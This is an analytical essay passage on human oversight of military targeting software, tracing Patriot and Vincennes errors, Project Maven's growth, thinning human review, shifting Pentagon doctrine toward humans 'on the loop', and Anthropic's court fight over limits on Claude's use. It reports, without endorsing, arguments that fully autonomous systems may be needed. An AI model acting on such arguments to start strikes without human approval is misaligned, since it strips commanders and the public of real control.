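They set three conditions for meaningful control. An operator must understand how the system selects targets and where it is weak, know enough about the situation, and be able to scrutinise what the machine proposes. The Patriot crews of 2003 fell short on at least the first and third. Bode told Ruigrok (2026), in *How AI is reshaping the rules of war*, that operators sometimes have as little as ten seconds to decide, which is hardly enough to verify a target independently. Hawley says the US military required weapons to remain under "positive human control", but nobody had clearly defined the phrase. In practice, he says, it could mean little more than "a warm body" at the console.

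Patriot's history from 1984 to 2003 fits this argument well, but the later years fit it less well because the Air Force imposed a stricter approval rule and kept it for over a decade. Flight 655 is also hard to reconcile with the argument, because the crew had enough control to overlook correct data. Bode and Watts selected cases in which something had gone badly wrong, which show how control fails but not how often. A catalogue of current features also cannot establish how much control crews had forty years ago. Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* objects that people interpret "meaningful human control" very differently, which makes it difficult to say when it has declined.

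Defenders of automation reply that the speed of attack left no alternative. Hawley, despite his criticism, agrees that people who insist on approving each shot could be overwhelmed by a large salvo of ballistic missiles. An essay in War on the Rocks similarly argues that a ship's self-defence can work less well with a human in the loop than without one. Hawley says the Air Force's approval rule often left too little time to get permission to fire at a ballistic missile, and calls it lucky that no more missiles came.

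The need for speed justifies having an automatic mode, but it doesn't explain why batteries stayed in that mode amid tens of thousands of friendly flights, or why the Army shortened training. It also doesn't fully explain the Vincennes shootdown. Rogers had under five minutes and was also running a gun battle, and Crowe was right that nobody could recheck every report. But Crist pointed out that a quick look at the adviser's own console would have shown the aircraft climbing.

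The Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway* argues that designers and campaign planners also exercise control earlier, when they set a system's limits or decide where to use it. The 1984 guidance against automatic mode was one such control, and it might have prevented both shootdowns if the Army had followed it. Bode and Watts accept that early decisions matter but consider the moment of use decisive. The F-18 case supports them, because the planners' safeguard failed when one officer misunderstood what "ready" would do.

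Another defence is that safety records improved, but this is harder to assess. Showing it would require the rate of mistaken engagements and near misses per hour that crews spent in automatic mode around friendly traffic, measured over many years. Neither Hawley nor the Defense Science Board's public summary gives such a rate. The absence of further Patriot shootdowns in Iraq proves little, because the crews were no longer firing. The errors in later tests suggest that the restriction protected aircraft more than any gain in the crews' skill did.

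### From seconds to hours, and from rules to learned models

The organisational failures and the problem of rare targets could both recur in any headquarters that uses an AI-DSS. Early success can make a cautious rule look unnecessary, and managers can wrongly conclude that a capable machine lets them train people less. If nearly all the lorries in a district belong to farmers and merchants, even a program with a low error rate can fill much of a target list with harmless lorries, because real targets are so rare. A mistaken label such as "launcher" can also pass from screen to screen as easily as "F-14" did.

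Speed is a much weaker excuse for brief human review in strike planning than in air defence. A Patriot crew has seconds to respond to an incoming missile, while a staff planning a strike on a warehouse may have hours. If its analysts have only twenty seconds for each nominated target, a commander can cut the number of nominations or add people. The time pressure comes close to that of air defence only when a target is about to move or is already attacking someone.

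The software in an AI-DSS also differs from that in earlier air defences. Engineers could attribute Patriot's false missile track to radar interference, and analysts of the Vincennes tapes could compare the computer's data with each operator's actions, down to the buttons pressed. Investigators of an AI-DSS could also log operators' actions, but the model would still be opaque. An AI-DSS may also have to infer what a person is doing from their movements or calls, whereas radar measures an object's height and speed. Bode (2025) warns in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* that the output of such systems lacks the context people usually need to understand human behaviour.

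Hawley wants crews to learn from experience when to trust a system, which works best if the system changes little. Patriot's software changed in distinct upgrades, and a user test of one ran from May 2012 to January 2013, according to DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office. Developers can retrain an AI model far more often, and each new version may make different mistakes even though the screen looks the same. An analyst who has spent a year learning where the old version fails may then watch for the wrong errors.

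Feedback is also less certain. Within eight hours of the Flight 655 shootdown, the US command in the Gulf knew that an airliner was overdue at Dubai. After a mistaken strike on a house, staff may record the target as destroyed and move on. Unless someone investigates the site or talks to the survivors, neither the analysts nor the developers will find out that the system was wrong.

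## How did people's work change as the US military adopted Maven?

The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017 because drones were filming more video than its analysts could watch. The project's first software marked objects in that video. By 2026 its main product, the Maven Smart System (MSS), was showing staffs possible targets on a shared map, suggesting aircraft and munitions, and passing on the order to strike. More than 100,000 people were using MSS by September, according to James Mazol, a senior defence official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026).

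Much of the public history comes from *Project Maven* (2026), a book by the Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of the book, notes that the Pentagon classifies the project's budget and has for years exempted it from reporters' freedom of information requests.

### Labelling drone video, 2017 to 2019

In the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, Bateman and Manson (2026) describe five people who stared at drone video all day and still missed a lot. Maven was meant to address this with computer vision, software that picks out objects in an image. For an early demonstration, a start-up trained a model, for $120,000, to put a white dot on the screen whenever a certain object appeared. Robert Work, then deputy defence secretary, approved Maven and wanted it in the field by the end of the year. Marine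 Colonel Drew Cukor ran it until late 2021.

The team met Work's deadline by sending its algorithms to special operations troops in Somalia. Kraus reports that the troops found the software useless and disconnected it. After a Maven contractor worked with them, they sometimes found it helpful. During one live raid, an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. But more than half of Maven's detections were wrong.

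Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, citing Defense One, gives a much better figure from the same early period, about 80 per cent accuracy a week after combat trials began. Both figures could be right if they measure different things. Suppose a video shows 100 vehicles, and the software finds 80 of them but also marks 100 huts and boulders as vehicles. It has found 80 per cent of the vehicles, but 100 of its 180 marks, or 56 per cent, are wrong. An engineer might report the 80 per cent, while the operator has to deal with all 180 marks.

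By the end of 2018 Maven had reached more than 60 sites, at least eight of them in Afghanistan, though many potential users were still reluctant to adopt it. Most early users added its detections to the program they already used to watch drone video. This made the detections fairly easy to check, because the video was on the same screen. Troops could also work without Maven, as those in Somalia had shown by unplugging it.

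Cukor wanted Maven to go beyond marks on a video and give officers a digital map on which they could click a white dot, get its coordinates and strike the target. The idea divided his own team. He had hoped Google would build the map, but Google let its Maven contract lapse after employees protested. Cukor then took the idea to Palantir, whose prototype became MSS.

### Trials with the 18th Airborne Corps, from 2020

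OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes a summer 2020 trial by the 18th Airborne Corps, an Army formation that deploys at short notice. A program scanned satellite images of a base in North Carolina, picked out a decommissioned tank and prompted soldiers to confirm the choice. After they confirmed it, the system sent a message to a rocket launcher.

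Later that year the corps began a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* reports that in the first exercise, soldiers and Marines used commercial satellite images and an algorithm to find an inflatable tank in the open. Sending the target's details digitally to a Marine missile unit took more than 12 hours. Republic World's *US Army’s Scarlet Dragon Experiments Revolutionize Targeting with Maven Smart System* reports that the corps later cut that time to under a minute.

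The exercises moved Maven from intelligence work into artillery. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study from a research centre at Georgetown University, found that the move caused friction between the two communities, partly because it used money that intelligence officials had meant for analysis. The move resembles what Mahoney and Thelen call conversion. Work's founding memo told the team to "integrate artificial intelligence and machine learning more effectively across operations", which was broad enough to cover either purpose. But the new purpose was pursued openly. Cukor had long wanted to connect intelligence with operations, and General Michael Kurilla, who commanded the corps, championed the idea.

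Soldiers and programmers worked on MSS together in 90-day cycles, each tied to an exercise. Company engineers sat beside the soldiers, taught them the program and noted what frustrated them. Many soldiers were sceptical at first, and one told Manson that the program didn't work. With experience, they became more selective. When they noticed that changing weather had made an algorithm less accurate, they asked the developers to improve it, and they sometimes switched algorithms off.

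This is some of the best evidence of effective oversight in Maven's history. The soldiers knew the software well enough to see it getting worse, and had the authority to stop using it. They also had access to the engineers, which few later users could expect.

They had good reason to be careful, because in tests Maven reportedly identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts working with the corps. Its training images came largely from deserts, and it did worse elsewhere.

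Kurilla judged the developers by how efficiently the corps could process targets. Army leaders came to hope that MSS would let firing units make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" in an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If 20 people shared that work equally and did nothing else, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. A single commander who had to approve all 1,000 would have 3.6 seconds for each.

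### Did 20 people match a cell of 2,000?

Probasco reports that the corps, with about 20 people in its targeting cell, matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Iraq cell, widely seen as the most efficient in US military history, drew on more than 2,000 staff. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls this comparison the most striking public measure of what the system adds to productivity.

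Probasco's team interviewed current and former members of the corps, Pentagon officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024. It also watched one development exercise, in June 2023. The corps supplied data from MSS and gave the team access to its training. These are good sources for the study's main question, how the Army and its contractors managed to build MSS, but weaker support for a comparison with a wartime headquarters twenty years earlier. The study cites no source for that comparison and doesn't define "performance", which could mean targets per hour, minutes per target or something else.

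The two headcounts may also cover different groups. The corps's figure covers people in the cell, while the Iraq figure could include staff who supported it from elsewhere. A full count for MSS would also include the engineers at the exercises, the people who labelled training images, and staff from at least 21 companies, or as many as 70 according to some interviewees.

A larger problem is that the study compares an exercise with a war. Scarlet Dragon starts with simulations and ends with units firing live rounds at practice targets. The staff in 2003 had to find hidden people and vehicles, often near civilians, and a mistake could kill someone. The organisers of an exercise know where the practice targets are, so they could have measured how many false targets the 20 people let through, but the study gives no such figure. It compares output and does not show how well either group reviewed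 the targets.

Later writers have stated the result more firmly. *Beyond Targeting*, published by CSET, the Georgetown centre that also published Probasco's study, describes a 20-person team "accomplishing" what had required a team of 2,000. The comparison is still decent evidence that MSS removes a great deal of clerical work, but it would not justify cutting the number of people who check targets.

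### "Points of interest" for Ukraine, from 2022

Part of the corps deployed to Europe within 48 hours of Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 and helped US European Command run a targeting cell. Maven's models did badly at first because nobody had adapted them to snow or tanks. Staff gathered more satellite images, including pictures of the long line of Russian armour heading for Kyiv, and called companies such as Microsoft to get algorithms retrained overnight.

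By May the corps was often sending the Ukrainians packages it called "points of interest". The Americans avoided the word "target" so as not to imply that the United States was itself fighting Russia. According to Kraus, a package often gave an elevation, a time and a slightly imprecise location. On some days the corps passed on 70 of these with Maven's help, and on its busiest day 267, or about one every five and a half minutes.

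Under this arrangement, Americans decided whether a detection was worth passing on, and Ukrainians decided whether to fire. Two separate checks could make the process safer if the Ukrainians had their own view of the place, such as from a drone. But each side could also assume that the other had checked. Manson says that sometimes only seconds passed between an American finding something and the Ukrainians acting on it, which leaves little time for a second check. No published figures show how many of the points were wrong.

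The label may also have affected which rules applied. American procedure requires staff to validate a target, and a package that was not quite a target might not have needed the same validation. If so, the new label was a case of layering.

### From one corps to every command, 2024 and 2025

After Ukraine, MSS spread through all the armed services. Senior officers brought it with them to new posts, as Kurilla did when he took over Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East. NATO bought its own version in spring 2025. *Point, click, destroy*, another review of Manson's book, reports that Maven has detected rocket launchers in Yemen, drug boats in the Caribbean and migrants crossing the southern US border.

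Published counts of Maven's users come from officials, Palantir and the press, and they don't fully agree. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* reported in March 2026 that Maven had more than 20,000 active users, four times as many as in March 2024. CSIS dates the 20,000 figure to May 2025. Palantir's chief technology officer had already told Congress in 2024 that Maven had "tens of thousands" of users, according to a Reuters story that Newsmax carried.

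| Date | Users | Source |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | About 5,000, working back from the fourfold growth | Tom's Hardware |
| 2024 | "Tens of thousands" | Palantir's testimony, in Newsmax |
| May 2025 | More than 20,000 | CSIS |
| January 2026 | About 50,000 | Mazol, in Harper |
| 2026, before September | Roughly 80,000, an extrapolation | CSIS |
| September 2026 | More than 100,000 | Mazol, in Harper |

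CSIS arrived at 80,000 users by applying Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. Starting from 20,000 in May 2025, that rate would give about 50,000 in January 2026, which matches Mazol's figure, and about 127,000 by late September. The figure in Palantir's 2024 testimony is the outlier, and Palantir may have counted everyone with an account, whereas Tom's Hardware counted active users.

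Many Maven users do not work on strikes, so the number of users is a poor measure of how many people review targets. *Contracting personnel use AI, Maven Smart System simulation during warfighter exercise* (Williamson, 2025) describes Army purchasing staff practising with a simulated version of the Maven Smart System (MSS). By September 2026 the Pentagon was also using MSS for supply chains, force readiness and budget data, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley*.

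For analysts who use MSS, the work moved onto one screen. They used to consult separate systems, sometimes from printouts, and Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, recalled people moving detections by hand between eight or nine of them. Central Command's version of MSS drew on 179 data sources in 2024. But each manual transfer also made somebody look at the entry again, so a unit that removes the transfers loses those checks unless it deliberately adds others.

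Training lagged behind Maven's adoption. The U.S. Army article *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training* describes a week of instruction for trainers in February 2026 and plans for a standard eight-hour operator course. Mike Clowser, who led the training plan, said "Maven's use is being fielded so fast" that the Army had to deliver training as quickly as possible. Eight hours may be enough to learn the interface, but the corps's soldiers had learned to spot a failing algorithm over repeated exercises, with its developers beside them.

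The Marine Corps also gave people access before it had finished its guidance. From August 2025, dozens of Marine units could use MSS, but only on the military's secret-level network. Under a licence that began on 1 October 2026, every Marine command, including the reserves, could use it on any suitable network. Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, reports that about 5,500 Marines had used MSS in the month before an August training meeting. The Marine Corps said it would publish an implementation plan separately.

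By then, switching off the software had become much harder. The Marines had replaced their manual procedure for situation reports with a Maven application. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes Stanley as saying that MSS had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. Mahoney and Thelen call this kind of change displacement. Soldiers can still switch off a single bad algorithm, but a headquarters that has retired its older programs can't go back to them for a week while somebody investigates a fault.

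### Who has run Maven?

Responsibility for the software has also moved. The office of the under secretary of defence for intelligence ran the original project team. In 2022 the Pentagon decided to split the project. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial images, took over the computer-vision models and other image work. The new Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) paid for the MSS licences and managed the functions that dealt with text. In October 2022, Demarest (2022) reported in *Pentagon’s Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says* that the CDAO was still waiting for its share because Congress had not passed a full budget.

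Under the split, a false detection on the MSS map was a fault in one agency's model, but the officer saw it in software that another office paid for. On 9 March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy defence secretary, ordered that all oversight of MSS move to the CDAO within 30 days and made the Army responsible for future contracts with Palantir. The order puts one office in charge of the program that users see, but that office is also responsible for spreading AI through the armed forces, so it has a reason to favour rapid adoption.

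Feinberg's memo also directed that MSS become a program of record by the end of September 2026. This means a program that the Pentagon has formally approved and entered in its long-term budget. Much of the money for MSS had previously come from experimental or temporary sources. Permanent funding makes a system harder to cancel, but a separate budget line helps Congress ask questions about it.

It is not publicly clear whether the change took effect by the 30 September deadline. On 22 September, Harper still described it as something Feinberg had directed, and Terrill's 21 October article on the Marine licence doesn't mention it. Some statements make the change sound complete but refer to something else. DVIDS's *The Brain of the Battlefield*, a military news item, quotes a member of the Army's V Corps on the recent announcement "officially naming" MSS a program of record, which seems to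 mean Feinberg's memo. ExecutiveGov's *Justin Fanelli Details IT Modernization, Tech Pilot Strategy* reports in October that Project Dynamis, which supplies MSS to major commands, is a program of record, but Dynamis is a Marine Corps program. Probasco had noted in 2024 that part of the original Maven project was already a program of record at the NGA, while the corps's version of MSS was not.

### The war with Iran, 2026

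The US military used MSS on its largest scale yet in Operation Epic Fury, its 2026 campaign against Iran. CSIS says the system helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what had been possible before MSS, though it doesn't give the earlier number. Officials said they had used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours. Stanley put the total at 13,000 targets in 38 days.

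A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but each decision could have taken longer because several teams can work at once and staffs usually prepare the opening strikes of a campaign well in advance. The average over the 38 days was about 340 targets a day. The later strikes matter more for judging oversight because staff had to find and check more of those targets during the war. Manson expected many of these later targets to be moving. No official has said how many targets came from lists drawn up before the war, or how many the staff rejected.

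By this time MSS also included large language models, which generate and summarise text. The military got these models, mainly Anthropic's Claude, through Palantir, even as Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over limits on Claude's use. GZERO Media (2026) cites Manson as saying that MSS could process around 1,000 targets a day before it had these models and 5,000 with them. Even 1,000 is about three times the average number of daily strikes on Iran, so the software's speed probably did not limit the campaign.

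Manson says the language models speed up the steps around a decision but do not find targets in images. Sean Batir, a former Maven technology chief at the NGA, told her that the models can search thousands of detections for patterns over time, help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions, and help develop courses of action. Officials say Maven processes about six million pages of text a day.

A language model's conclusions are harder for an analyst to check than a vision model's labels. When a vision model labels a crane lorry as a launcher, the analyst can look at the picture and disagree. But if a language model concludes from 400 intelligence reports that a warehouse supplies a missile unit, the analyst has to open the reports to find out whether it misread any. Reading them all would use up most of the time the model saved, so the analyst will probably check a few or none.

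The four points of comparison show how much changed around the approval. The last column is the least certain because few errors involving Maven have become public.

| Period | What does the system do? | Who must approve? | What checks come before approval? | Who answers for an error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone video, 2017–2019 | Marks people and vehicles | The commander, as before Maven | Screeners watch the same video | The commander, as before |
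| Corps trials, from 2020 | Finds targets and carries requests from analyst to firing unit | The chain of command | Soldiers confirm detections and can switch algorithms off | Little is at stake with practice targets |
| Ukraine, from 2022 | Helps find points to pass on | Americans release the point, Ukrainians decide to fire | One check by each army, sometimes seconds apart | Ukraine for the strike, with the American share unclear |
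| Wide adoption, 2024–2025 | Combines many data sources and suggests weapons | Commanders in each region | Review inside one program, by users with less training | Commanders for strikes, two agencies for the software |
| Iran, 2026 | Also summarises text and helps develop options | Commanders | Officials describe human review but publish no times or rejection rates | Commanders for strikes, the CDAO for MSS |

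### Has speed cost judgment?

CSIS argues that MSS "can speed up targeting decisions without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality" because it lets people quickly validate the labels that AI puts on images. CSIS relied on public demonstrations, unpublished Palantir documents, Manson's reporting and industry sources, which establish that users can review labels but don't show how carefully they do it during a war.

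Cukor gives a better argument for the claim. Before such software, he said, people spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. If MSS gathers the data, staff could work much faster and still give each target more thought than before.

But if Cukor's estimate of 3 per cent applies to the 2,000 people in the 2003 cell, they did as much analysis as 60 people working on it full time. Twenty people could do at most a third of that, so if they really matched the older cell's output, each target got at most a third of the human analysis it would have had in 2003. Both figures are rough, and Cukor was not describing the Iraq cell in particular. Still, anyone who cites both in favour of MSS has to accept that the software now does much of the analysis as well as the gathering. Whether judgment has suffered then depends on how accurate the software is. In reported tests,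 Maven scored 60 per cent and people scored 84 per cent, but those results predate the latest models, and CSIS says performance has since improved dramatically.

An Army artillery targeter whom Manson interviewed had distrusted the system at first but later came round to it. He described validating possible targets quickly as they appeared on his screen, agreeing with the algorithm again and again: "Accept. Accept. Accept." According to GZERO Media, he could see little of why the system had flagged them.

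His account, which is one man's memory of his own work, fits automation bias but doesn't prove it. An expert looking at clear pictures of tanks might be right to accept every detection after a second or two. Accepting a detection is also not the same as approving a strike, and other people may have examined his choices later, though they would have started from a list he had already accepted.

Some of Maven's supporters think more AI would have prevented mistakes. During the withdrawal from Kabul in 2021, a US drone strike conducted without Maven killed ten civilians. A member of the Maven team later claimed that the civilians would have lived if Google's resistance had not delayed the use of AI on drone video. An algorithm might have spotted people the crew missed, as one did in the bushes during the earlier raid, but it might equally have given the wrong car a high score. Nobody has published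 a test of the claim using footage from the strike.

Senior officers disagree about how far automation will go. Admiral Cooper promised that humans would always decide, but also claimed that AI can cut hours or days of work to seconds. General Chris Donahue, who led the 18th Airborne Corps when it was helping Ukraine, agreed with Manson that Maven is a weapons system and added that "ultimately all this stuff will become automated".

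The military could settle part of the argument with data it may already have. MSS handles requests digitally from the analyst to the firing unit, and the corps shared data from it with Probasco's team. If the program records each click, comparing one unit's review times and rejections in 2022 and 2026 would show whether the unit's checks had become less thorough as the number of targets grew.

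## How did US rules on human control change over the same years?

The Pentagon's main rule on human control of weapons, Directive 3000.09, dates from November 2012, before Project Maven began. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That wording remained in effect while Maven grew from a few trial sites to more than 100,000 users. Other texts changed over the same period, most of them in the first half of 2026.

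These texts differ in who can change them and how binding they are. Only Congress can change a statute. A president can replace a predecessor's memorandum by signing a new one, and the Pentagon's leaders can reissue a directive themselves. Joint doctrine consists of manuals on how the services carry out tasks such as targeting. Commanders normally follow it but may depart from it in exceptional circumstances.

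### A directive about weapons

Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, signed the first edition of the directive. According to a summary published at the time by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the directive aimed to reduce the likelihood and harm of failures that could lead to unintended attacks. It listed coding errors, enemy hacking, human error and breakdowns between person and machine among the possible causes. It defined autonomous weapons as those that, once activated, operate without "further intervention by a human operator".

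The directive's second edition took effect on 25 January 2023 and changed little. In the official news item *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, Garamone (2023) attributed the update to new technology, a reorganised department and a different security environment, but said the directive's core "remains unchanged". DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reported one addition, a working group to help senior officials review proposed weapons. The new definition of an autonomous weapon dropped the word "human" before "operator", but the directive defined an operator as a person, so the meaning stayed the same. An official quoted by Breaking Defense called the update "not a major policy change" and said the directive doesn't prohibit any particular weapon.

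Neither edition defined "appropriate" clearly. The vagueness is useful in practice because people can't be involved in the same way when a ship's gun is defending against a missile as when a staff is planning a strike for next week. But the vagueness also makes it hard to show that a given level of judgment is too low.

AI-DSS fall outside the directive because it governs functions in weapon systems, and an AI-DSS doesn't release a weapon. The directive also covers semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. An example would be a guided missile that an officer aims at the warehouse from the earlier example. The directive requires the Pentagon to test the missile but sets no requirements for the software that put the warehouse third on the officer's list, even though that software influences the choice the directive relies on as a safeguard.

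If the Pentagon officially adopted General Donahue's view that Maven is itself a weapons system, some of the directive's reviews might apply to MSS.

### Rules that do reach decision support

In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI, covering both combat and office software. Its use of AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Responsible" means staff exercise appropriate judgment and care and remain answerable for how they use the system. "Traceable" means they understand the technology well enough and others can audit its methods. "Governable" includes the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

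In the warehouse example, the principles would require an analyst who knows roughly how the vision model works and a headquarters that can turn it off. They don't set a minimum review time, require a second analyst or include a penalty for ignoring them. The 2023 edition of Directive 3000.09 refers to the principles, but the directive still covers weapons, not how staffs choose targets.

Congress has mostly asked for information. Section 1533 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 provides for a team to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models. Such a framework could reveal that a model trained on deserts does badly in a green valley, but not that analysts have begun to clear its detections in twenty seconds. Another provision, *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, requires the defence secretary to report waivers of the directive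 to Congress. The directive doesn't cover AI-DSS, so Congress would learn nothing about a targeting program from these reports.

### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

The joint targeting doctrine applies directly to the staffs that use MSS. The newest edition the public can read is from 2018. The Pentagon issued newer editions in September 2024 and April 2026, and the April edition is unclassified but unpublished. Bloomberg reviewed it and described it in a June report carried by NDTV. The public knows the text only through Bloomberg's quotations and a few official comments. A Joint Staff spokesperson named two "key updates": a new chapter covering AI and a stronger focus on reducing civilian harm.

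According to Bloomberg, the new chapter describes current practice as "human in the loop", with a person starting each action. It predicts a shift to systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would put the person on the loop. It suggests that the speed of future wars and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

Moving an officer from "in the loop" to "on the loop" changes what happens when she doesn't act, even if her rank, screen and information stay the same. Suppose the system lists forty candidates in an hour, and she can properly examine ten of them, at six minutes each. The other thirty wait if she is in the loop, but if she is on the loop, the system goes ahead with them unless she stops it. If she has to leave her desk, the system goes ahead with no candidates in the first arrangement and all of them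 in the second.

How much this matters depends on what the doctrine means by "actions". Sending a drone for another look at the warehouse without human approval would use some fuel and might well prevent a mistake, which is very different from sending a firing order. The passages Bloomberg quotes don't specify which actions are covered, though the phrase "completely autonomous systems" suggests more than moving cameras. Bloomberg called the document the most explicit sign so far that the Pentagon is focused on removing humans from life-and-death decisions, which is a strong reading of a sentence whose main verb is "may".

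Bloomberg also found repeated warnings in the doctrine, including that the military "must exercise caution to avoid over-reliance on AI output without human oversight". The doctrine says AI-enhanced decisions raise serious moral and legal dilemmas that call for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but it does not supply them. An appendix on past attempts to automate targeting cautions that automation "is not a replacement for human thinking" and holds commanders responsible whatever tool they use, so on paper a commander would answer for a strike that the software had started.

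Another quoted passage, relevant to the checks before approval, suggests that AI may compare data from several platforms to corroborate what they have collected. Suppose a drone video and a satellite image both appear to show launcher trucks at the warehouse. If the same vision model labelled both, their agreement might only mean that it had made the same mistake twice. A report from someone in the town would be a more independent check. A program that displayed the two matching labels as "corroborated" could make the evidence look stronger than it was.

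Software could also add checks that staffs now skip. Bloomberg reported that several targeting experts hope for more AI for this reason. One example was an automatic comparison with public sites such as Google Maps, which would flag anomalies for a person to review. Such a check might show that half the warehouse is a grain store. The benefit would depend on whether someone had to resolve the warning before the strike.

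A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This reply is about present practice and the disputed chapter is about the future, so both could be accurate. But the official didn't specify which decisions are critical, and used "select" narrowly, since MSS already finds possible targets and shows them to people. On the day the story appeared, Cameron Stanley of the CDAO announced a network of AI agents for battle management and targeting. He also promised to keep human judgment "at the center of every targeting decision".

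### The June memorandum

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinded President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 of October 2024 and its accompanying guidance. That guidance had listed prohibited uses of AI and minimum safeguards for high-impact uses. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the replacement as a decisive shift from prioritizing cautious governance to prioritizing fast adoption.

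The memorandum's public text mentions "human oversight" once, in a complaint that America's competitors use AI with little regard for it. It requires American systems to be controllable, among other things, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and to "take corrective action as needed". A person on the loop has that ability, so a system could meet the definition without anyone approving each action beforehand, although nothing in the memorandum forbids a stricter arrangement. Commanders and agency heads remain accountable for lawful use and for civil liberties. The civil liberties group EPIC dismisses the assurances on constitutional rights and privacy as "lip service" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

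The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and required a review every year after that. The update is meant to ensure the deliberate adoption of "AI systems that respect the chain of command". That phrase is broad enough to include decision support, but the memorandum doesn't require the Pentagon to extend the directive to it. The update was still pending on 24 July, when Just Security published *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026). No new edition appears to have become public by early December, though the Pentagon could have issued one quietly, as it did with the April doctrine.

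### How supplier contracts became a form of oversight

An armed force that uses a commercial AI model normally accepts the supplier's terms, which can forbid things the law allows. This makes the supplier a kind of outside overseer. It can refuse a contract, train its model to decline certain requests or withdraw its product. It also knows a good deal about how the model fails. But it may see little of what users do on a classified network, and the public did not choose it to oversee the military.

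Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon tested how much power a supplier has. According to the company's court petition, as described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government. In September 2025 it demanded access to the model for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

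Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, then extended the demand to suppliers generally. In his AI strategy of 9 January 2026, he ordered a new policy requiring them to accept "any lawful use" of their models. According to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026), the order implied that the department would also reconsider its own earlier restraints. Anthropic's limit on autonomous warfare was stricter than the government's published rule, Directive 3000.09, because the directive bans no weapon outright. Accepting "any lawful use" removes that limit.

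NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* reports on Anthropic's $200 million Pentagon contract of July 2025 and the position of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He accepted that the military, not companies, must make operational decisions, and said the two exceptions concerned broad areas of use. He also argued that current AI was too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon argued that a supplier's restrictions could make a tool fail during an operation.

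Neither restriction stopped the military from using Claude for decision support, and it did so in the war with Iran. The limit on autonomous warfare would have become relevant to targeting if commanders had moved from asking a model for options to letting it start attacks.

In March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, which barred defence contractors from using the company's technology in their Pentagon work. The government had traditionally used this label for foreign adversaries. Anthropic challenged both designations in separate courts and got opposite results. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, struck one down. She found that it was retaliation for the company's public criticism rather than a response to a credible threat, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*.

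The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation two to one on 25 September. The Straits Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of AI startup Anthropic* quotes the majority's worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her view that the law does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk of this kind.

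Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" into one that could reach every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not yet announced a decision.

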